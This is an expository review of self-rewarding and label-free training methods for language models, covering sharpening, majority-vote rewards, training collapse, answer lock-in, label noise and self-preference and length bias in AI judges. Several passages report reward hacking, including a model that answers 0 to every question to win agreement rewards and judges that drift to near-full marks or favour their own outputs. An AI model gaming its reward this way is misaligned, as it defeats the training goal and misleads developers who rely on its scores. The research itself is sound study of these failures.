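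With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the method needed a small amount of human data to teach the judge. Using 2% of a dialogue dataset (1,525 examples), it scored 0.955 on an automatic measure of helpfulness, compared with 0.958 using all the data. Standard RLHF scored 0.924 and 0.932 respectively. Mistral-7B-Instruct could already judge well enough to skip this step. After training on 200 summarisation prompts with 21 answers each, it beat its starting version in 95% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. However, the judge favoured long answers, and the trained models' outputs grew longer.

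### Allowing for unreliable labels

The original SAIL assumes that the oracle's labels are correct on average. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) drop this assumption in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*. They suppose that for every pair, the true preference probability lies within some distance $\rho$ of the one the labels follow, and train the policy to do as well as possible in the worst case.

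This sounds much harder to solve, but it adds only one term to SAIL's loss. For a given pair, the expected loss changes in a straight line as the preference probability changes, so the worst case is always at one end of the allowed range. Moving to that end adds $\rho$ times the difference between the loss if A wins and the loss if B wins. For the logistic function, that difference is simply the gap between the two implicit rewards. The worst-case loss is therefore

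$$L_{\rho}(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{SAIL}}(\theta) + \rho\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big|\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_2)\big|$$

In the worked example, where the gap is 0.3, $\rho = 0.075$ gives a penalty of 0.0225. The penalty discourages strong preferences in general and disappears when the policy equals the reference model. The formula holds for ordinary language models, but the guarantee that training converges covers only a simplified policy with a fixed list of answers.

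Li and colleagues tested the idea on such a policy, with seven parameters and 12 possible answers to each prompt. They biased the labels towards a stylistic feature whenever it conflicted with true quality. With $\rho = 0.075$, the robust method lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 and beat plain SAIL on this measure in all ten runs. Measured against the true preferences, its loss was slightly higher than plain SAIL's, at 0.6931 compared with 0.6923.

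That 0.6931 is also $\log 2$, the loss of a policy identical to the reference model. The average gap between log-ratios fell from 0.49 to 0.0025, so bad labels did less harm to the robust policy mostly because it learned almost nothing from them. A much smaller penalty preserved nearly all of plain SAIL's true reward. An ordinary KL penalty, tuned for the same purpose, did about as well as the new one in the worst case. Choosing $\rho$ is difficult in practice because no one knows how wrong the labels are. Li and colleagues suggest, among other options, estimating it from disagreement among annotators.

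A single small $\rho$ may be the wrong way to describe the error in self-made labels. If the policy gives the leap-year answer with the invented Caesar anecdote a 90% chance of winning, but only 20% of people would choose it, covering the error would require a $\rho$ of 0.7. The theory doesn't allow a value that large, because $\rho$ must stay below 0.5. A penalty anywhere near that strength would also keep the policy from learning much from its correct labels.

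## What a model can learn from its own confidence and agreement

The implicit reward in DICE and SAIL still carries information from old preference labels. Other methods use no preference labels and reward a model only for being confident in an answer or for giving the same answer repeatedly. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that a model can't learn new facts about the world by processing its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that such training instead makes existing knowledge easier to use. For example, if a model already gives the right answer half the time, training might make it give that answer nearly every time.

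### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening, which means moving probability towards the responses a model already rates most highly. In the simplest version, the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. The solution to the standard RLHF objective, which multiplies the reference model's probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales, then becomes

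$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Each round therefore raises the old probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them so that they add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the power is 2.

Suppose the prompt is "How many leap years were there from 1896 to 1904, counting both ends?" and the model replies with just a number. The correct answer is 2, because 1900 was not a leap year. The model gives three different answers, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each square by that sum gives the probabilities after one round. The new model becomes the reference for the next round.

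| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

If the model's most common answer is 2, which is correct, training raises its accuracy from 50% to 98%. If its most common answer is 3, because it usually counts 1900 by mistake, and the correct answer is second most common, training lowers its accuracy from 30% to 2%. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so training reinforces the most common answer in both cases.

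Average accuracy can still rise. If ten questions have these same probabilities, and the favourite is correct on seven and the second answer is correct on the other three, the model starts with an average accuracy of 44%. After enough rounds it always gives its favourite, so it gets 70%, although nobody told it which favourites were correct. Further sharpening can't take it past 70%.

### Generating and verifying

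The difference between 44% and 70% is an example of the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it by comparing two accuracies:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}(y = y^*)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ver}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbf{1}\big(f(x, \{y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(n)}\}) = y^*\big)\big]$$

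Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is any rule that picks one of $n$ sampled answers, such as a majority vote, a judge's verdict or the highest probability. The gap is positive when the picked answer is right more often than a single sample. The paper found a positive gap with majority voting on three of its test datasets.

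Huang and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because recognising a good response can take much less computation than finding one. A language model can score a finished response in one pass, but finding its single most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no one knows an efficient method that always works. Suppose 60% of a model's responses begin with "The" and split evenly among three continuations, while the other 40% are all the same sentence, beginning with "Leap". That sentence is the most likely response. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, starts with "The" and produces a response half as likely. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding finds the most likely response once that response has more than half of the total probability, so sharpening only has to raise its probability above half.

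One experiment used a model's own confidence to choose among its answers, drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the one the model rated most probable. This was more accurate than a random sample for every combination of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, though every model beat it on at least one dataset. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. Sometimes more samples lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or because the most probable responses were short ones that left out the reasoning. Choosing by majority vote, or by log-probability divided by response length, generally gave larger gains.

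The team then fine-tuned models on the selected responses to try to make a single sample as good as the best of 50. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, this raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini by 19% relative to greedy decoding. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the gain was under 2%. These are favourable cases, since the team picked combinations that had already done well in the sampling test and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

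Larger models may have more to gain. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Gap* that one version of the gap grows steadily with pretraining compute.

### What more rounds can guarantee

Huang and colleagues analysed a single round of training. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to repeated rounds, again with log-probability as the reward. Their main quantity is the policy condition number:

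$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

In this formula $y_t^*(x)$ now means the response that the model in round $t$ gives the highest probability, rather than the correct answer. In the leap-year example the condition number starts at 2 and falls to 1.5 and then 1.2. Long responses have much higher condition numbers. If a response has 100 tokens and the model never gives any next token more than a 90% chance, the condition number is above 37,000.

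Fu and colleagues count a round as a failure on a prompt if the model still gives its own favourite response a probability of at most one half. They prove that for some hard problems, every algorithm's failure rate after one round is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's condition number, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. If $\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, a single round has a substantial chance of failing however clever the algorithm.

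For $T$ rounds, they prove an upper limit on how often the final model gives its favourite a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right)$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. The starting model's condition number appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and $\kappa_0 = 50$, that term is 7.1 after one round and 2.1, 0.6 and 0.2 after the next three, while the first term stays at 10.

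The formula gives weaker support than it appears to for Fu and colleagues' conclusion that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. Because $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. The fading term is therefore never larger than the permanent one, so extra rounds can at most halve the limit. A starting model that is very unsure of its favourites also makes $c$ small, which raises the permanent term.

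The guarantee also covers only how well the model agrees with its own most likely response. A model that answers 3 to the leap-year question with complete confidence satisfies the guarantee perfectly. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim at any external preference. They present the theory as an explanation for experiments like Yuan and colleagues', but Yuan and colleagues used written grades as rewards, and these needn't follow the model's log-probabilities.

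### Votes and certainty as rewards

Questions with a single checkable answer offer the clearest test of these ideas, because researchers can hide the answer key during training and then use it to measure both the labels and the final accuracy. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough comparison so far in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) normally rewards a model when its answer matches the key. The unsupervised version bases the reward on the model's own output instead.

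A majority-vote reward comes from agreement among samples. The model answers a question several times, and each response gets

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its final answer is the most common one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If eight responses to the leap-year question end in 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, the four that end in 3 get a reward of 1. Only the final answers are counted, so differently worded responses can support the same answer. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, this reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at 50% would rise to 73% after one round and 88% after two. He and colleagues prove that the policy eventually gives only the initial majority answer if that answer remains the majority throughout.

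Certainty rewards come from the probabilities the model assigns while writing. He et al. tested four of them alongside majority voting, and all five eventually failed, though in different ways.

| Reward | What it measures | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common final answer | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | How far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response | Slow loss of accuracy |
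| Token-level entropy | How concentrated the next-token probabilities are, averaged over the response | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all the tokens | Very short responses |

Rewarding a model for the probability of its whole response encourages short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response is about 13,000 times as probable as a 100-token one. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive, but the model can then raise its average by padding a response with phrases it can easily predict.

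### Gains followed by collapse

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on the answer key. They tested it on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. Early in training, majority voting did as well as the answer key or slightly better. Then the model's accuracy fell while its majority-vote reward kept rising, which is a case of reward hacking.

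The researchers tried to prevent this by tuning the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per question. Nearly every setting eventually led to collapse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Sharpening explains the gains better than it explains the collapse. If the model converged on its initial majority answer to each question, accuracy would rise to that of the first vote and stay there, like the 70% in the example above. A fall below the starting point means the model no longer gives many of its initial majority answers, so the condition in the proof no longer holds. One likely reason is that the same network answers every question, so training on one changes its answers to others.

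Training on one question at a time looks much more like pure sharpening. He et al. trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems for 100 passes, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model's greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more confident in its original greedy answer.

With larger datasets, the timing of the collapse depended heavily on the starting model. Reward accuracy is how well the rewards from voting match those from the answer key. It fell almost to zero by step 200 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a related model already fine-tuned on worked reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version lasted longer.

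He et al. propose using this difference to choose models for ordinary reinforcement learning. They measured the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% for seven models, and found that models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from training with the answer key. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than fully training all seven. The training in this test needs no correct answers, but measuring reward accuracy does, so their description of the test as needing none is only partly right.

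The team trained the model for 600 steps on datasets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Repetition doesn't explain the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the stable 32-problem run and most problems only once in the 16,384-problem run. The researchers suggest that a small dataset lets the model memorise its answers through small, local changes. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the starting model, about half that of the model trained on 512.

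A small set also suits test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. Training by majority vote on the 40 problems of one competition test raised accuracy on that test and on a harder one, and the model's general ability didn't collapse. The model can still become certain of wrong answers. Even so, training on 32 problems where nearly every initial majority answer was wrong improved its accuracy on other tests.

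Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, show how much the gain from majority voting depends on the difficulty of the questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on three unlabelled test sets, once with majority votes and once with the correct answers. The last column shows the gain from voting as a share of the gain from correct answers.

| Test set | Before, % correct | Majority votes | Correct answers | Share of gain |
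|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 67% |
| AMC | 33.1 | 52.3 | 82.6 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 22.1 | 62.7 | 26% |

The runs with correct answers trained on the answers to the test questions, so their scores are an upper bound, not a fair measure of skill. Still, as sharpening predicts, voting recovers most of the possible gain on questions where the model's most common answer is usually right, and much less on hard ones. On AIME, agreement among the samples rose much faster with voting than with correct answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit.

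He and colleagues think this problem may be avoidable in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A solution takes some search to find but only a single calculation to check. The model wrote solutions, judged in a separate prompt whether each was correct, and trained on those judgments. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the model learned to write wrong solutions that it would judge correct. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

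The base version of that model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so the method needs a model that follows instructions well. He and colleagues classify this reward as external, but the same model still does the checking. The checker resembles the judge that Yuan and colleagues used, applied to a task where judging is easy. A proof checker or a program that runs code is more clearly independent, because it doesn't change as the policy learns.

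### Answering 0 to everything

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using a majority vote among 16 responses as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model was giving 0 as its final answer to every question, and every response earned the full reward because they all agreed.

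The model could still solve the problems. In one response, it correctly calculated that a solution contained 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as the answer. Another response did the same with a physics problem whose answer was a formula. Sixteen samples agree on 68.4 only if all sixteen calculations are correct, but always answering 0 earns the reward for agreement on every question without any calculation.

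The outcome again depended on the starting model. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, improved with majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward went up. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Rahman and colleagues made majority voting work for Llama-3.2-3B by first continuing its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuning it on 43,500 problems with full reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not work, so the model apparently needed practice at reasoning towards an answer as well as more mathematics.

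Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that answering 0 to every problem would fool a majority vote. Their method, CoVo, also uses the working, checking at each step of a response which of the sampled final answers the model gives the highest probability. A response earns more if its own final answer is the most likely one at most steps, and less if a different answer was still more likely late in the working. A response that works towards 68.4 and then states 0 should score badly, at least until the model starts giving 0 the highest probability during the working.

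CoVo raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 68.2% on MATH problems, compared with 65.4% for the original model when shown a few worked examples. It beat some methods trained with the answer key. But CoVo has to compare different final answers, so it gives little guidance once all the samples agree. It includes a bonus for less predictable reasoning to keep the answers varied. Voting among several different models could also make a model less likely to reinforce its own mistakes, as long as the others don't share them.

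### When a wrong majority locks in

Majority voting can reinforce an answer that wasn't the most likely one at the start. When two answers are close, the runner-up can win the first few votes by luck, and training then increases its lead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely this is.

In the simplest case, training on one answer affects the others only through the rescaling of probabilities. Let $\zeta_0$ be the initial gap between the two leading answers, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For small training steps, the chance that the runner-up ends up as the model's settled answer is approximately

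$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the effective size of a training step, $\bar{\sigma}$ measures the accumulated luck in the votes, and $\Phi^c(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. If the gap is zero, each answer has an even chance. If the gap equals $\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}$, the runner-up wins 16% of the time, and at twice that gap it wins about 2% of the time. Making the steps a quarter as large halves the noise, which would turn the 16% into 2%. This protects whichever answer is ahead, so it helps if the favourite is right and hurts if the runner-up is.

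In a real network, all the answers depend on shared parameters, so lowering the probabilities of the third- and fourth-placed answers also changes those of the top two, often by different amounts. One of the top two may lose probability because the network represents it much like an answer that training is making less likely. Hwang and colleagues found that the simple formula predicts real training badly for this reason, and derived a corrected one that includes the effect. The corrected formula uses only the initial probabilities and a measurement of how the parameters link the answers, both available before training.

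They tested their predictions on three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark for each model. A question counted as locked in when one option reached a probability of 95%. Before any training, they simulated each run and recorded the predicted winning option's chance of winning. These forecasts were clearly more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, although the predicted chances were somewhat too high or too low, depending on the model.

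Lock-in was very stable. The team kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and once an answer had won, no other answer overtook it in any of the 1,792 cases. Lock-in could also shut out a correct answer. For the smallest Qwen model, the favourite was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions.

Training on many questions together made the results less predictable from the starting probabilities. The initial favourite won 83% of the time when each question had its own training run, but only 68% of the time when the model trained on 64 questions together. This supports the idea that interference between questions helps push models away from their initial majority answers, although the study didn't follow any model to the kind of collapse Rahman and colleagues saw. Because the forecasts are available before training, developers could use them to find the questions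 whose outcomes are uncertain and collect a few human labels for them.

### From checkable answers to preferences

The math of sharpening applies to any text. For example, a policy rewarded with its own log-probability would concentrate on its most likely explanation of leap years, whether or not people liked that explanation. On open-ended prompts, its answers would probably also become less varied, even where people would welcome variety.

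The implicit reward behaves slightly differently. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before preference training and $\pi_1$ the model after it. If DICE optimised its first-round reward exactly, with the same $\beta$ throughout, the next policy would be

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

So an answer that preference training made 7.4 times as probable would have its probability multiplied by 7.4 again before rescaling. This amplifies what the model learned from the preference data rather than what it already tended to write. That is a good reason to prefer the implicit reward to raw confidence, although it amplifies mistaken preferences just as much.

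Written judgements are harder to fit into the theory. A model may notice a flaw when judging that it often fails to avoid when writing, and self-rewarding can use that difference. Huang and colleagues point out that a judge's score can serve as the reward in their framework, but they didn't test one. The framework also doesn't guarantee that the judge will be right. If the model believes the Caesar anecdote both when writing and when judging, self-rewarding has no difference to use.

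The experiments on collapse are much narrower than the algebra. He and colleagues exclude general self-rewarding methods like that of Yuan and colleagues from their study. The safe limit of 128 problems comes from one small model trained on mathematics, and could easily be different for conversation. The lock-in formula assumes a fixed list of single-token answers, and Hwang and colleagues leave free-form answers as an open question. Two explanations of leap years, for example, almost never match word for word, so a majority vote among such explanations requires a way to decide which ones mean the same thing.

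For open-ended prompts, the counterpart of the answer 0 would be something a judge rewards on every prompt, such as a confident tone or a particular format. A self-trained judge can stop distinguishing between answers, as the Meta-Rewarding judge did when it learned to give nearly every answer close to full marks. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* predicts that feedback will become more prone to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. Such a failure would be harder to notice than the ones in mathematics, where He and colleagues had an answer key and could see accuracy fall while the reward rose. For open-ended answers, the nearest equivalent to an answer key is a fresh set of human comparisons.

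## Biases in self-generated labels

Self-rewarding training can still work with a surprising number of wrong labels if the errors are unrelated, because each update combines many labels and unrelated errors largely cancel. Coherent errors, which push training in the same direction on many prompts, accumulate. For example, if a judge picks the longer answer whenever it is unsure, every batch trains the policy to write longer answers.

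### Random errors and shared errors

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examines why, in mathematics, training on majority votes often recovers most of the gain from training on an answer key. Its explanation is that a question's own label hardly affects the model's answer to it, because all the questions in a batch contribute to one update of shared parameters. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them.

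To measure the harm from wrong labels, they split the update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{self}} = (1-a)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

Here $G_{\text{self}}$ is the update from the model's own labels, and $G_{\text{true}}$ is the update from correct labels on the same responses. The shrinkage $a$ is the share of the correct update that is missing from $G_{\text{self}}$, and the misdirection $E_\perp$ is the part of $G_{\text{self}}$ at right angles to $G_{\text{true}}$. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so extra steps can make up for it. Misdirection teaches the model something other than what the correct labels would teach.

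On average, random flips in the rewards only shrink the training update. Suppose a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, and each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected rewards become $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the gap between them falls from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$. Training uses only the differences between the rewards for responses to the same question, so the expected update shrinks by the same factor. With 20% of the rewards wrong, the expected update keeps its direction and 60% of its size.

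For wrong majority labels, Wilson and colleagues prove that the size of the misdirection relative to the correct update, $R$, satisfies

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch, $\varepsilon$ is the share of them with a wrong label, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one prompt's sideways error and correct gradient. The alignment $\rho_e$ is close to 0 if the errors on different prompts share no direction and 1 if they are identical, and $\rho_g$ is the same measure for the correct gradients. As the batch grows, the misdirection $R$ falls toward $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, which is zero when $\rho_e$ is zero, however many labels are wrong.

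Here is the formula with 20% of labels wrong, errors as large as the correct gradients, and $\rho_g = 0.02$, close to the value measured for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Prompts per batch | $R$ if errors share no direction | $R$ if errors are as aligned as the correct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 2,560 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The team then measured the updates of five models before training and compared their directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Even two updates from the answer key don't match closely if they come from different questions, so their agreement is the upper limit for this comparison. The last column corrects for the limited number of questions, and values slightly above 1 reflect sampling error.

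| Model | Key against key | Votes against key | Votes against key, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

Wrong votes barely changed the direction of the update. To test whether this depended on the kind of error, the team flipped the same share of correct labels on Qwen3-1.7B-Base either at random or by length. The length rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table shows the corrected cosine between each resulting update and the true update.

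| Share of labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

When 30% of the labels were flipped, flipping them by the length rule turned the update slightly away from the correct direction, while flipping them at random left it intact. Label accuracy would not distinguish these cases, because it is the same in both.

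A good direction at each step doesn't guarantee a good result at the end. In 26-step training runs on Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of the model's majority answers on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with the answer key. Errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. These runs were far shorter than the hundreds of steps after which other models collapsed in majority-vote training. One of those models answered 0 to every question, an extreme case of consistent error.

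### From mathematics to preferences

Wilson and colleagues measured only mathematics, so extending this result to preference labels is an inference. The arithmetic of random flips does carry over to DPO. At the start of training, the policy's implicit reward gives each answer in a pair an even chance of winning. Flips reduce the average update towards the better answer from a multiple of $\tfrac12$ to the same multiple of $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, again a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. With 20% of labels flipped, the average update reaches zero once the policy gives the better answer an 80% chance of winning, so the policy ends up less confident but still ranks the pair correctly.

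Reward models also perform well when some of their labels are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised scored 80.4% on RewardBench, and one with half randomised scored 75.7%. With entirely random labels, the score fell to 53.2%, close to chance. In the same experiments, a systematic shift in annotators' use of the rating scale did little harm. This seems consistent with the argument above, because such a shift probably doesn't favour any particular kind of answer.

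Errors in preference judgements seem more likely than wrong votes to share a direction. Miscounting leap years and misreading a chemistry problem are unrelated mistakes, but a judge applies the same preferences to every prompt. In the mathematics experiments, an ordinary reward model had a corrected cosine of 0.982 with the true update. The deviation from 1 was small but statistically clear, and more prompts would not remove it.

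Corrections for random errors can therefore be unsuitable. Robust DPO assumes that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. It subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels and divides by $1-2\varepsilon$ (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *DeDPO* (2026) tested several noise-resistant methods on image preferences labelled by AI. With labels from a Qwen model, ordinary DPO beat all of these methods, which the paper attributes to systematic differences between the model's preferences and people's. With another set of labels, ordinary DPO did worse than the noise-resistant methods.

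### Self-preference

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own or its model family's output more than people do. Measuring it requires an estimate of quality that doesn't come from that judge, because counting how often the judge picks its own answers doesn't show whether those answers are better.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. One annotator labelled each pair for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and a colleague reviewed the work. For each judge, the team calculated how much more often it chose a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the corresponding excess for six control judges.

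For example, suppose people choose GPT-4's answers in 50% of comparisons, the control judges in 54% and GPT-5 in 65%. GPT-5's excess is 15 points and the controls' is 4, so its self-preference is 11 points. The controls are there because AI judges may like some feature of GPT-4's writing that people don't, without any of them favouring a relative. Some measured results, averaged over the five criteria, were:

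| Judge | Model that wrote the answer | Self-preference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3-70B | +5.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | −3.2 |

The bias was positive in nine of the 12 combinations of judge and related model, by at least 5.2 points. It was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with written criteria. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but bias was relatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

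*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference without human labels by using only pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models, and a pair qualified if its scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of these pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose a designated answer both times in 43% of pairs, so its self-preference was 31 points, the highest of the 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −23 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them.

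The baseline in that study mainly accounts for how often a judge gives the same verdict when the order of the two responses is swapped. It doesn't correct for a judge's tendency to favor a style it also writes in. For example, a judge that rates bullet points highly and also uses them would show self-preference on this measure even if it rated other models' bullet points just as highly. Control judges would remove this effect only if they also rated bullet points highly.

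Some apparent self-preference disappears when models judge choices instead of writing. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above those of other models, but nearly every other judge also rated them among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, average self-preference was 0.003 points. The models wrote no stories, so the test can't detect a preference for their own wording.

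Judges scored selections labelled "your own" about 0.4 points higher than those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this effect. Hiding authorship is therefore an easy and sensible precaution, although a judge may still recognise its own style.

Another remedy is to make the judge compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority verdict. This reduced Yang and colleagues' measure of the bias by 31.5% on average.

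In a purely self-rewarding loop, the policy writes both answers in each pair, so self-preference can decide the winner only if the policy prefers some of its own answers to others, such as the more typical ones. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes self-preference to familiarity, with judges favouring text to which they assign a higher probability. If that's right, self-preference in such a loop would partly amount to sharpening, which shifts the policy further towards answers it already considers likely.

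### Length

Length bias means preferring a longer answer more often than people do. People often prefer longer answers too, so a judge that picks them 60% of the time isn't necessarily biased. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. The gap was largest for GPT-4o-mini, at 11.3 percentage points. For overall quality, the gap was close to zero when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers also contain different material, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

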